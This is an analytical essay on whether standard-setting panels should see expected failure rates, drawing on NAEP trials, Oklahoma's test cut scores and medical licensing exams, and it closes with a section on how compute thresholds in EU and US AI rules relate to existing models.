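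Timing may still not be the cause of that gap. The chart group with early data started almost 15 points above the other, before either had seen any impact data. When it learned that only 3.6 percent of students would reach its Proficient cut score, it lowered the cut score by 12 points in the next round. Between those rounds, the other chart group had the same kind of discussion and the same charts but no impact data, and it raised its cut score slightly. When it saw impact data later, it lowered its cut score by 11 points, almost as much as the first group had.

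With only two groups of ten, this could be a coincidence. One group started with a higher cut score, 179.4, and might have lowered it anyway. It is also unclear why the late-data group would have been troubled by 22 percent of students reaching Proficient, when the civics groups were content with cut scores that 20 to 32 percent would reach. The panelists talked mostly about the Advanced level, which almost no students would reach, so they may have lowered the Proficient cut score along with the Advanced one to keep the levels in proportion.

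The impact data gave panelists very little information about where to set the Advanced cut score. The late-data chart group lowered it from 215.7 to 201.3, a full standard deviation on the scale, but the share of students reaching it was 0.0 percent before and after. A panelist who wants at least a few students to reach Advanced can tell from a zero that the cut score is too high, but not how far to lower it.

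In Round 2, the writing groups that had seen impact data early disagreed more about all three cut scores than the groups using the same method without the data. In the early-data chart group, individual Proficient cut scores ranged from 167 to 197 in Round 1 and from 130 to 190 in Round 2. Some members apparently lowered their cut scores drastically because of the 3.6 percent, while others hardly reacted. Saunders and Linton's panels, by contrast, agreed more after seeing pass and fail rates.

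### Keeping the cut scores from before and after

ACT's technical advisers proposed a way to show panelists impact data while preserving their earlier judgments. Panelists would rate the questions for three rounds without impact data, and staff would record the resulting cut scores. Panelists would then see the data and could adjust their recommendations, producing a second set of cut scores. The advisers expected the second set to go to the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees NAEP and makes the final decision.

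This was a compromise with the Board, which wanted the levels to rest on descriptions of what students should know and be able to do. The advisers had long favoured including impact data, and they argued from the field trials that it would not significantly change the outcome. If that is right, the main reason left to show the data is that some panelists find them reassuring. But in the writing trial, one group more than doubled the share of Proficient students after seeing the data.

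The two sets would be most useful to a board in a case like that one. The board would receive cut scores of 165.7 and 154.4 and could ask the panelists why they had changed their minds. With only the second number, it would not know that the panel's original cut score, based on its reading of the descriptions, put more than three quarters of students below Proficient. The two sets would have been less useful from the civics item-map group with late data, whose Basic cut score barely changed, from 153.2 to 153.1.

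The difference between the two sets can't be attributed to impact data alone. In the field trials, staff also encouraged each group to agree on its cut scores at that stage, so part of any change may come from the pressure to agree. But keeping both sets takes little extra work, since panelists have already made the first judgments.

According to *Developing Achievement Levels on the 1998 NAEP in Civics and Writing* (Chen, Loomis and Fisher, 2000), the plan for the pilot studies that followed the field trials was to show panelists impact data after Round 3. Each panelist would see what share of students would reach the levels under her own cut scores and under the group's. In the civics pilot, staff accidentally left out the group's figures, so panelists saw only their own.

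Showing panelists the failure rate for their own cut scores could have quite a different effect from showing them the rate for the panel's. In the invented panel of five, a cut score of 24 would fail 14 percent of examinees, and a cut score of 28 would fail 37 percent. Suppose the panelists at 24 and 28 both think that about a quarter should fail. If each sees only her own figure, the first has a reason to raise her cut score and the second to lower hers, so their cut scores move closer together. If they see only the panel's failure rate of 30 percent, both have a reason to lower their cut scores. The first might not lower hers if she noticed that it is already below the panel's, but she would need the panel feedback to work that out.

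Before the operational panels met, ACT planned to ask the Board to let panelists see the group's impact data earlier, after Round 2, and again after Round 3. Panelists would have had a full round to use the data while rating questions. But the last cut scores set without the data would then have come from Round 2, when panelists had had one less chance to correct their mistakes. A panel needs an extra round to give panelists time to work with impact data and still record cut scores that the data didn't influence.

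For the operational writing panels, the advisers wanted panelists to have enough time to discuss the group's impact data, and thought discussing their individual figures was less important. They decided against showing reference data from other tests. In February 1999, they recommended that the Board adopt the levels for both subjects as the panels had set them.

### Oklahoma's standards of 2017 and 2024

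Oklahoma has twice asked panels of teachers to set cut scores for its reading and mathematics tests, with very different results. The difference shows how much can depend on the information a state gives its panels, although it doesn't isolate the effect of impact data.

In 2017, Oklahoma wanted its proficiency rates to match those from NAEP. This would close what officials called the "honesty gap" between the share of students a state calls proficient and the share NAEP does. Joy Hofmeister, who became state superintendent in 2015, described NAEP as "a baseline" in the National Assessment Governing Board's *Oklahoma Looks to NAEP to Raise Expectations for Students*. The 2017 panels used NAEP's Proficient score as a reference point while they worked, according to the Sequoyah County Times' *When setting test rigor, Oklahoma education officials wanted to avoid a ‘thumb on the scale’* (2025).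 Their recommendations were close to NAEP's standard, and the state education department made only limited adjustments.

The department ran the 2024 panels differently. Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues reviewed the process for the state in their 2025 *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report*. They found that panelists based their judgments largely on written descriptions of each level and saw impact data only after they had finished. Only a smaller group of panelists, who then compared the cut scores across grades, could take the impact data into account. The evaluators found no evidence that anyone had shown the panels NAEP results or the effect of the old cut scores.

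The panels' cut scores classified 51 percent of Oklahoma's third graders as proficient or better in reading. The old cut scores would have classified 28 percent of the same children that way. Across grades 4 and 8, the state's new proficiency rates were higher than NAEP's by an average of 22 percentage points in English and 8 in mathematics. Davis-Becker and colleagues compared Oklahoma with six neighbouring states and found average gaps of 15 and 5 points for the whole group.

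Seeing the impact data too late may not be why the panels set low standards, because many other things had changed since 2017. The state no longer told panels to aim for NAEP's standard. It had revised its descriptions of the levels, although the evaluators found nearly all of the 2017 expectations for proficient readers in grades 3 to 6 in the new version. The department and its testing company, Cognia, had also prepared their own benchmark cut scores, which panelists saw after each round. In third-grade reading, the benchmark would have classed 44 percent of children as proficient, compared with 28 percent under the old standard.

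The evaluators asked for the round-by-round results but did not receive them. Those results might have shown when the panels changed their standards and what they had seen just before. Without them, nobody can tell whether the benchmarks led the panels to set a lower standard or whether the panels would have done so anyway. In third-grade reading, the teachers' final standard was well below the benchmark.

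Panelists' reactions to the impact data suggest that seeing the data earlier would not have restored the old standard. In most grades, the mathematics panelists wanted more students in the top two levels. The English panelists in most grades wanted fewer students in the lowest level and more in the one above it, which would mean lowering the Basic cut score. If panelists had seen the data in time to act on them, they might have set even more lenient standards. To bring the cut scores back up, the state would probably have had to show panelists NAEP results and explain why it wanted to match those results.

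A gap between a state's proficiency rates and NAEP's also doesn't prove that a panel made a mistake. NAEP's Proficient level requires competence in "challenging subject matter", and a state may reasonably want its own label to mean something less demanding. Oklahoma's 2024 proficiency rates fell within its neighbours' range in every grade and subject except third-grade reading, where its 51 percent was slightly above the highest neighbour's 48. The state had not decided which comparison mattered.

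Ryan Walters, the state superintendent in 2024, said he had wanted his department to stay neutral and let teachers use their expertise. Marianne Perie, a testing expert who had worked on the 2017 standards, told Oklahoma Voice that a neutral department should not have suggested cut scores. Staff had also told panelists to consider the benchmarks without letting them influence their judgments, which is hard to do.

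Oklahoma law gives the final decision to a separate body, the Commission for Educational Quality and Accountability. It approved the 2024 cut scores without seeing how they compared with NAEP or the old standard. Martinez-Keel (2025) reports in *Oklahoma board raises rigor to restore ‘truth and transparency’ to student testing* that Chad Buckendahl, one of the evaluators, later told the commission's members they had probably had less than half the information they needed. The panels may have had good reason to work without these comparisons, but the commission, which was accountable for the result, lacked them too.

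In May 2025, the commission voted unanimously to discard the 2024 cut scores and restore those used from 2017 to 2023. The commission's staff explained in *Understanding Oklahoma's 2025 Assessment Results* (Office of Educational Quality and Accountability, 2025) that the commission wanted to match national benchmarks, close the honesty gap and make sure that students labelled proficient were on track for college and careers.

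That year, the share of third graders proficient in reading fell from 51 to 27 percent, according to KGOU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025). Almost all of this fall came from the change in cut scores, because 28 percent of the 2024 third graders would have been proficient under the restored standard. The commission advised the public to compare 2025 with 2023 and treat 2024 as an outlier, Jennifer Palmer reported for Oklahoma Watch.

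### What panelists see and whether they understand it

How a state presents outside results to a panel can affect how much weight they get. The Center for Assessment, which works with US states on their tests, recommends in *Using Reference Data to Inform Standard-Setting* (2025) that a state first decide what influence it wants the data to have, and then choose the timing, explanation and format to suit.

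The Center for Assessment expects early data to shape panelists' first ideas, and warns that panelists may use late data cautiously or ignore it because they find it hard to give up a position. The civics groups that saw impact data late behaved this way, but the writing group that dropped its Proficient cut score by 11 points did not. The advice is plausible, but it comes from professional experience rather than experiments on timing.

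How a facilitator explains the results can affect whether panelists use them. If she says that the state wants "proficient" to mean "ready for college", panelists have a reason to take college-entrance results seriously. If she calls the same results just another piece of information, they may ignore them. Oklahoma's panelists knew in 2017 that their state wanted to match NAEP, but in 2024 they had benchmarks with no clear explanation of their purpose.

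Staff can show NAEP's proficiency rate next to the rate that the panel's own cut scores would produce. A panel that has just put 51 percent of children at Proficient might then learn that far fewer are Proficient by NAEP's standard, and feel that it has failed. Staff could instead mark the point on the state's scale that corresponds to NAEP's standard before the panel starts. The Center for Assessment expects this to cause less discomfort. The outside standard is also more likely to anchor panelists' judgments this way, because they see it before they form their own view.

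The Center for Assessment treats the choice of reference data as a policy decision. If a state only wants to know which students meet its written descriptions, it has no technical need to show panelists how students did on another test. But if officials already know that the public will reject proficiency rates far below NAEP's, the Center advises them to bring that information in early. Otherwise, a panel may spend days on a recommendation that the state would not accept.

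ACT was careful about format in the field trials. The first time panelists marked their ratings on Reckase's charts, the rows were labeled with letters instead of scores, because staff worried that panelists who could see the scores would aim for a particular cut score and focus less on the descriptions. Staff presented the impact data in bar graphs and pie charts. After the writing pilot, the advisers asked for simpler figures, because the sheets showing panelists their individual impact data had printed percentages to six decimal places.

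Some panelists still misunderstood the impact data. In the writing trial, members of the booklet groups had placed more than 1 percent of their booklets at Advanced, and couldn't see why the data showed almost no students there. They pointed out that a real student had written each booklet. But ACT had picked the 40 booklets to cover the full range of achievement, so strong writing was much more common among them than among students nationally. Staff explained this several times, but the panelists still struggled to reconcile the data with how they had classified the booklets.

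When staff asked for final cut scores, these panelists also tended to write down the percentage of students they wanted *within* each level, although the form asked for the percentage *at or above* it. These can be very different numbers. If 95 percent of students reach Basic or better and 47 percent reach Proficient or better, only 48 percent are within Basic. A panelist who reads "95 percent" as the share within Basic would think hardly any students were proficient, and might lower the Proficient cut score for no good reason.

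Questionnaires are a poor way to detect such mistakes, because people who have misread a chart will usually say they understood it. By the last round of the writing trial, 37 of the 40 panelists said they understood their tasks. Oklahoma's panelists also said they understood their feedback, but without results for each round, the evaluators could not check whether the panelists had used it sensibly.

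Before each vote, staff could test whether panelists understand the impact chart. They could ask each one whether raising the Proficient cut score by five points would increase or reduce the share of students who reach it, and roughly what share would then be in the level below. Anyone who gets the direction wrong needs help reading the chart before her next cut score is counted.

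## Should expected failure rates influence a standard at all?

The case for ignoring expected failure rates starts from the purpose of a standard. A pass mark for surgeons sets out what a surgeon must be able to do, which depends on what patients need. The number of this year's trainees who can do it depends on who applied and how good their teachers were. Patients need no less from a surgeon when more trainees fail, so the failure rate gives panelists no reason to move the pass mark, even if they have read the impact chart correctly.

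Professional guidance often describes standards in terms that fit this argument. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* advises UK examiners to label performance levels by the purpose of the examination, for example "day one consultant". Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe a cut score as the point that best separates candidates with enough knowledge and skill for safe, competent practice from those without. Neither description mentions how other candidates performed. Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, saw the appeal of ignoring normative data, since judges can then assert "what should be rather than what is", but still wanted them to see the data.

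### A weak year of surgeons and an exam that safe doctors fail

Suppose 200 trainee surgeons sit a final examination with a pass mark of 70, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. Last year the average was 78 and 16 percent failed. This year's trainees did worse on questions repeated from last year, so the board knows they are weaker and the test is no harder. Their average is 74, and 31 percent fail. To get the failure rate back to 16 percent, the board would have to lower the pass mark to 66. About 30 trainees would then qualify with scores that would have failed last year, and their patients would bear the risk. In this case the board should ignore the failure rate and keep its pass mark.

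Suppose a board tries out a new examination on 1,000 doctors who have practised safely for years, and 95 percent of them fail. If the board wants a pass to mean "able to practise safely", either the pass mark is in the wrong place or the test has the wrong questions. The argument for ignoring failure rates therefore goes wrong at its last step, because the share who fail can be evidence that the panel misjudged the test, even though it doesn't change what a doctor must be able to do.

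The failure rate is evidence here only because the board also knows that the doctors are safe. Nearly everyone in Chicago's untaught pilot group fell short of the telemetry pass mark, but that was no reason to lower it. A board may also doubt the safety records, because a doctor can practise for years without meeting the rare emergency that half the questions are about. Candidates for a first licence have no such records. Margolis and colleagues point out that people who fail a licensing examination never get a licence, so nobody can find out how they would have practised.

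### When the failure rate reveals a mistake

Panels sometimes set pass marks that look badly wrong. Shepard quotes a 1979 paper by Schoon, Gullion and Ferrara, who had worked with expert committees on minimum standards. The committees often chose levels that would have failed more than half the candidates. All the candidates had completed accredited programmes and closely supervised field work, and Schoon and colleagues believed the great majority were competent to start work.

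Simple arithmetic shows how much a figure like that can prove. Let F be the share of examinees who fail and N the share who really are not competent. Then

share wrongly failed − share wrongly passed = F − N.

An implausible failure rate can show that a cut score is wrong. If 55 percent of a group fail and only 10 percent are not competent, at most 10 percent of the group deserved to fail and did, so at least 45 percent are competent people who failed. A plausible failure rate doesn't show that the cut score is right, because when 10 percent fail and 10 percent are not competent, the examination may still have failed entirely the wrong people.

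Panels can plausibly make large mistakes, because their results depend so much on the procedure. In a study by Skakun and Kling that Shepard cites, 23 percent of general surgery candidates would have failed under one method of judging the questions and 46 percent under another. At least one of those figures must be a poor guide to who is ready to operate.

A panel's threshold can be wrong by the panelists' own judgment, even though specialists no longer believe in a "true" standard, as the National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) notes. Nichols, Twing and colleagues (2010) argue in *Standard-setting methods as measurement processes* that the procedure measures something real, the panelists' own idea of how someone at the threshold performs. A panelist may believe that most of the trainees she supervises are ready, and also give estimates that would fail half of them. The two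 are inconsistent, but she might never notice without seeing the failure rate.

How far she should move depends on how sure she is of each belief. Suppose scores have an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, and a panel sets a cut score of 70, which fails 31 percent of candidates. Supervisors think about 10 percent are not ready, which implies a cut score of 62. They say the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, so the cut score of 62 is uncertain by about four points either way. If the panel's cut score also has a standard error of four points, and the two errors are independent, the best compromise is 66, which fails about 18 percent. If the panel's standard error is only one point, the compromise is 69.5, so the panel should hardly move. Supervisors may also judge their own trainees too leniently, which would be a reason to give their figure less weight.

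A panel shouldn't simply take this average, because it doesn't identify which questions the panel misjudged. But the example shows that a surprising failure rate rarely justifies moving the cut score far enough to produce the expected rate. A surprisingly low failure rate can also justify raising the cut score. If everyone passes an examination but supervisors know that some candidates are unsafe, the panel has probably set the cut score too low.

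### When a board needs more people to pass

Boards also lower standards for reasons that have nothing to do with mistakes. Shepard describes a teacher certification test in Georgia that covered only minimal content, with a pass mark that represented the very least a teacher could know. To be safe, the state then lowered the pass mark by three standard errors of measurement. The test came into use during a teacher shortage, and too few candidates passed to fill the jobs. The state threw out the standard and set a new one that would pass closer to the number of teachers it wanted.

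After so many allowances, the original pass mark is unlikely to have been too high by accident. Georgia needed teachers, and a class may be better off with a weak teacher than with none. That is a legitimate reason to lower a pass mark, but it doesn't show that the people just below the old one were competent.

The committee responsible for the national licensing examination for landscape architects in the United States did something harder to defend when it switched from the Angoff method to the Nedelsky method. In the Nedelsky method, panelists cross out the wrong answers that a borderline examinee would recognise as wrong and assume the examinee guesses among the rest. Studies had consistently found that this method gives lower standards. According to Shepard, the committee switched specifically to bring pass rates closer to what state boards expected, a motive that would not have been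 apparent to someone reading the new procedure.

Decision theory makes the difference between the two reasons clearer. Suppose a board can estimate the probability that a candidate with a given score is competent. If wrongly passing someone costs *a* and wrongly failing someone costs *b*, the board should pass candidates whose probability of being competent is above

a / (a + b).

If passing an unsafe surgeon is nine times as bad as failing a safe one, a candidate should pass only if the probability that they are safe is above 90 percent. If a shortage triples the harm of failing a safe surgeon, the ratio falls to three to one and the required probability to 75 percent. The pass mark drops even though nobody has learned anything new about the test or the candidates. Stone's *A Standard of Importance* cites a similar point by Wright and Grosse, that "failing the possibly incompetent" requires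 a higher standard than "passing the probably competent".

The number of failures matters in this calculation because it can change how much harm each one does. A hospital can rearrange its shifts if it loses one new nurse, but it may have to close wards if it loses forty. Boards can seldom quantify this harm exactly. Shepard recommends trying a few plausible ratios, such as two to one and three to one, and seeing how each would change the pass rate.

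Impact data have an evidential use, when they show that a panel misjudged the test, and a policy use, when so many failures would leave too few qualified people. These uses justify different revisions. A panel that has misjudged the test should review the questions, correct its estimates up or down as the evidence indicates, and keep the correction permanently. A board facing a shortage should first consider other solutions, such as letting people who narrowly failed work under supervision while they retrain. If it still has to lower the pass mark, it should do so only as far as the shortage requires, raise it again afterwards, and admit that a pass gives the public less assurance in the meantime.

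The profession's own guidance allows for both kinds of reasoning. The National Academies quotes the main US reference, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, as stating that cut scores embody value judgments as well as technical and empirical considerations. The quoted edition, from 2014, is still the latest. *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), announced the committee that will write its replacement, and that committee was still asking members for input at AERA's 2026 meeting. The National Academies also cites a 2006 handbook chapter by Hambleton and Pitoniak, which describes standard setting as a blend of judgment, psychometrics and practicality. That description is accurate, but blending them makes it hard to find out later why a pass mark moved.

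### Whose failure rate, and from which year?

Even a panel that wants to use impact data only as evidence has to rely on results from particular people at a particular time. In New Jersey, teachers sorted pupils into those who had mastered mathematics and those who hadn't, and staff looked for the score that best separated the two groups. For 16- and 17-year-olds, this produced a pass mark that every pupil reached. The weakest pupils may have already dropped out of school, leaving only borderline pupils among those whom teachers classed as failing. If so, a failure rate calculated from the same pupils would also have been misleadingly low.

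Another objection is that impact data favour the status quo. If schools have taught mathematics badly for ten years, panelists will come to regard the resulting scores as normal, and a standard that demands more will look unrealistic. Shepard concedes that high schools sometimes let pupils graduate without basic skills because this is the norm, but also argues that nobody can form expectations without norms. What we think a doctor must know depends partly on what other doctors have managed to learn. That seems right about where expectations come from, but it gives a panel much more reason to consult the profession's long experience than to adjust to this year's failure rate.

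California avoided the problem of the weak year by choosing a fixed comparison. It had an examination that let 16-year-olds leave high school early, and set the pass mark at the median score of a representative sample of pupils about to graduate. Hambleton, Powell and Eignor asked how anyone could defend a procedure in which one person's result depends on who else takes the test. Shepard replied that the results didn't depend on this, because the sample was fixed and the pass mark would not change with the ability of the applicants. However, if the sampled pupils had poor schooling, the pass mark will reflect their low scores until somebody draws a new sample.

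Whoever chooses the comparison can also steer the panel. D'Brot writes from experience in *A System of Performance Standards* that some US states have used outside benchmarks to inform panelists and in some cases to persuade them to set higher cut scores, much as Oklahoma did with NAEP in 2017. Feldberg's *An Experimental Study of Standard Setting Methods for Diagnostic Profiles* supports this concern with an experiment in which panelists judged profiles of the skills examinees had mastered. Their cut point changed with the range of skills mastered across the profiles, while the number of profiles made little difference.

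Staff can steer a panel by choosing which accurate results to show it. After 2008, an average of 54 percent of UK graduates passed the first part of MRCP(UK) at their first attempt, compared with 36 percent of all candidates from medical schools elsewhere. Examiners who saw only the first group's results would think that 46 percent of candidates failed, while those who saw only the second group's would think that 64 percent failed at the same pass mark.

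These objections are good reasons to be careful with impact data, but panelists have a comparison in mind even when the data is withheld. A teacher with 15 years of experience already has a rough idea, from her own classes, of how many pupils would fail. Others can check accurate figures for a named group more easily than an impression she never mentions.

### What British examiners learned when they dropped their pass-rate limits

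The history of MRCP(UK) complicates the case both for using failure rates and for relying on content alone. Before 2008, its examiners combined Angoff judgments with the Hofstee method, under which they also set limits on the pass rate. This rule used failure rates as evidence about the judgments because, as McManus and colleagues explain, the boards thought that sharp swings in the pass rate were more likely to come from unstable judgments than from real changes in the candidates.

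For the first part of the examination, the examiners would accept a pass rate between 30 and 40 percent. They took these limits from earlier years, when candidates passed or failed according to their rank. The boards had meant to revise the limits over time, but never did.

In 2008 they switched to statistical equating, which has no such limits. The table shows UK graduates' average first-attempt pass rates for each of the year's three sittings.

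| Sitting | Before equating | After equating |
|---|---|---|
| First | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Second | 50.2% | 44.4% |
| Third | 55.2% | 63.8% |

The gap between the second and third sittings grew from 5 percentage points to 19. (McManus and colleagues give the later gap as 11.7 points, but that is roughly the difference between the first and third sittings.) New graduates can first take the examination in the third sitting, and the better ones probably do so as soon as they can. McManus and colleagues therefore conclude that the differences are real and that the old procedure had hidden them. If so, the boards had mistaken differences between groups for errors in their own judgment, and had adjusted the pass mark to compensate. Some candidates probably passed because the others in their sitting were weak, and some probably failed because the others were strong.

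McManus and colleagues doubt that the pass-rate limits caused this, because the calculated pass mark fell outside the accepted range in only one of 16 sittings. But any pass mark inside the range produces a pass rate between 30 and 40 percent by definition, so the limits also constrained the other 15 sittings. After equating, 58 percent of all UK candidates and 39 percent of all others passed in the third sittings. Unless UK candidates were fewer than one in 20, the overall pass rate was above the old ceiling, and the old rule would have raised the pass mark to lower it. In the second part of the examination, nine of 24 calculated marks fell outside the range, and the boards used the nearest pass-rate limit instead.

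The examiners' judgments of the questions hadn't kept the standard steady either, so this gives little support to having panels judge content alone. Equating kept it steady by using candidates' results on repeated questions, with no new judgment of what a physician should know. The improvement in predicting marks on the second part also appeared within each group, with the correlation rising from 0.618 to 0.651 for UK candidates and from 0.553 to 0.614 for the others. Prediction of the clinical examination, where candidates examine real patients, did not improve significantly in either group, although that examination is closer to what the public cares about.

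Better prediction also can't show that the pass mark is in the right place. McManus and colleagues usually express a candidate's mark as its distance from the pass mark for that sitting. If the boards had set every pass mark ten points higher, all these distances would have changed by the same amount, and the correlation would have stayed the same except for the effect of fewer people going on to the second part. The correlation is higher when the pass mark represents the same standard from one sitting to the next. The mark of 521 came from a sitting that still used the old method, so the limits of 30 and 40 percent, and the older ranking system behind them, helped set the standard that equating has preserved.

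The results therefore support using examinees' data to keep a standard steady. They are also evidence against treating an unusual pass rate as a mistake without checking whether the candidates have changed, which can be done with repeated questions.

### Who should see the failure rate

One option is to show the panel impact data. The International Association of Forensic Nurses' *Performance standards and the standard setting process* (2021) describes panels that review the test two or three times and examine the consequence of their decision to make the pass mark more accurate. It adds that there is no desired percentage of successful candidates. In principle, the panel then uses impact data as evidence but not for policy. Panelists are also best placed to find the mistake, because they can return to the questions. But an instruction can't stop a panelist from lowering her estimates because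 she feels sorry for the candidates or knows that her hospital is short of staff.

D'Brot would leave the consequences to a separate policy review. The panel judges content, and a committee of eight to 12 people then considers the impact data and how the cut scores would affect schools and pupils. The committee includes school administrators, members of the state board or legislature, people from higher education and a few of the original panelists. Some states let the committee change a cut score only if everyone agrees, and others require a two-thirds majority. A state can also limit the size of the change. D'Brot expects panelists to concentrate better on content when they know that someone else will deal with the consequences, but warns that the review may lower standards.

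This arrangement leaves policy decisions to people who can answer for them. NCSBN, the national council of US nursing boards, assigns responsibility for a licence's standard to the government body authorized to issue it. NBCRNA, the US board that certifies nurse anesthetists, also keeps the final say on its passing score, according to its *Standard setting process*. Mark Reckase's book *The Psychometrics of Standard Setting* treats standard setting as a way of connecting policy to test scores. On that view, a board that wants to account for a shortage should include it in the policy it gives the panel, so that panelists don't have to guess.

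If only the policy body sees the impact data, though, it has no good way to correct a misjudged test. Its members may notice that 55 percent of well-trained candidates would fail, but they haven't worked through the questions and can't tell which estimates were wrong. They can only compromise on the total instead of correcting those estimates. They could send the cut score back to the panel to reconsider, but then the panel has in effect seen the impact data.

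Both the panel and the policy body should probably see the expected failure rate, and every change to the cut score should be recorded with its reason. The panel would first set a cut score without seeing the failure rate, as ACT's advisers proposed for NAEP. It could then revise that score only by naming the questions it had misjudged and explaining why. The policy body could change the score further because of cost or supply, but would have to explain publicly why it did so.

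Panelists can still disguise a policy preference as a correction. Someone who wants fewer failures can claim to have misjudged a question. Staff can check whether the item performance data support the change, and whether panels raise cut scores when failure rates look too low as readily as they lower them when the rates look too high. If an agency's corrections almost always favour candidates, it is probably making policy decisions and presenting them as corrections.

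In the earlier example, the panel might lower its cut score from 70 to 66 after finding six questions that were harder than they looked. The board might then lower it to 63 for two years because hospitals can't fill their posts. If the record showed only the change from 70 to 63, the next board couldn't tell how much of it was due to the shortage. If the record showed both steps, the board could restore the three points when the shortage ends and keep the panel's correction.

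## What have people setting AI thresholds known about the models they would catch?

The people who set the main AI thresholds left thinner records than that. They published the final numbers, sometimes with a sentence or two of explanation, but did not publish any earlier numbers chosen without reference to existing models. Readers have to use legal texts, official statements and estimates that were public at the time to infer what these people knew.

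AI rules use two kinds of threshold. One describes something a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The other, a compute threshold, is set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute because developers can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But compute is only a proxy for capability, since two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

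For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of word fragments, or tokens, in the training text. Meta said its Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these figures by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ in American rules.

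For an AI threshold, the closest thing to impact data is the number of existing models above the proposed line. A testing agency has every examinee's score, but most AI developers keep their training compute secret, so regulators usually rely on outside estimates. The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also grows quickly as developers train larger ones, whereas a pass mark of 70 fails about the same share of candidates from one year to the next if the candidates are similar.

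### The European line and the most advanced models of 2023

Negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing for dangerous behavior and reporting serious incidents. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

In questions and answers published after the agreement, the European Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimated it at about 2.1 × 10²⁵.

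Existing models also shaped the standard. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A medical board using the same approach would define a competent surgeon as one at least as good as the best surgeons now in practice. Whoever turned the Act's definition into a compute threshold had to know at least roughly how much compute the best models had used.

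This makes it likely that GPT-4 influenced the choice of 10²⁵, but the Commission's explanation came later and doesn't show how the negotiators chose the number. They were also under political pressure from France, Germany and Italy, which had opposed binding rules for the underlying models a few weeks earlier. France and Germany each had a prominent developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, whose models were then far below the threshold, but this doesn't show that anyone chose the number to spare those companies.

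The threshold soon caught many more models. Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, came out in July 2024, a week before the Act entered into force. In June 2025, two months before developers' duties under the Act began to apply, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models from 12 developers that it believed had passed 10²⁵ operations (*Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, 2025). The count had risen from about two to more than 30 in 18 months, although the threshold had not changed.

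The negotiators had some reason to expect this. Researchers had already shown that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing roughly fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none. So the drafters seem to have known that their count would go out of date, even if they didn't publish a forecast of how fast.

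### The American line above every known model

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had used that many. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had used about a fifth as many. The order gave no reason for the number, which was to apply only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition.

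In late 2023, American and European officials chose thresholds less than six weeks apart, the Americans at 10²⁶ and the Europeans at 10²⁵. The few largest known models fell between the two, so the European threshold would have caught them and the American one would have caught no known model. That fits a European rule aimed at the leading models of the day and an American rule aimed at their successors, though this is an inference from the numbers, since the American order doesn't explain the choice.

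The same order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. At least one existing model was above that. Epoch AI estimated in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024) that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model published in 2023, used about six times that many operations. The order doesn't indicate whether its drafters knew about this model.

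President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, the first released model that Epoch AI believed had passed the order's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As far as outsiders could tell, no released model had crossed that threshold while the order was in force.

State laws still use the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. California's legislature had already used it in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and used it again in SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. SB 53 counts any later fine-tuning toward the threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a similar Illinois law as rules on transparency, safety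 frameworks and incident reporting.

In 2023, the compute threshold of 10²⁶ was above every known model, but by the time Newsom signed SB 53, outside estimates put Grok 3 and probably a few others over it. An expert group convened by Newsom had already reported, in June 2025, that compute thresholds were the most attractive of the measures based on development cost, and that they worked best in combination with other measures. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

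| Threshold | Adopted | Models thought to be above it then |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | Agreed December 2023 | GPT-4, probably Gemini |
| US executive order, 10²⁶ | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | None |
| US executive order, 10²³ for biological models | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | At least one |
| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ | September 2025 | Grok 3, probably a few others |
| New York's RAISE Act, 10²⁶ | December 2025 | Grok 3, probably a few others |

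### A forecast of how many models the lines will catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, produced something close to impact data for future years. They estimated how much computing power the world would have for AI, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to trends from 2017 to 2023. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (both 90 percent confidence intervals).

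Kumar and Manning also forecast that the number of models above any fixed threshold will rise faster each year. A regulator that can review 30 models a year might cope well at first and be overwhelmed soon after. For comparison, they considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far and catches every model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast for that threshold stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

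This forecast appeared in April 2025, too late for those who drafted the EU Act and the executive order. Those who drafted SB 53 and the RAISE Act could have used it, but neither law gives a count of models. They would have had to treat it with care, because Kumar and Manning warn that their database includes only notable models, which probably makes their counts too low. Such databases also rely on estimates for models whose developers disclose nothing, which would make the counts too high if outsiders tend to overestimate training compute.

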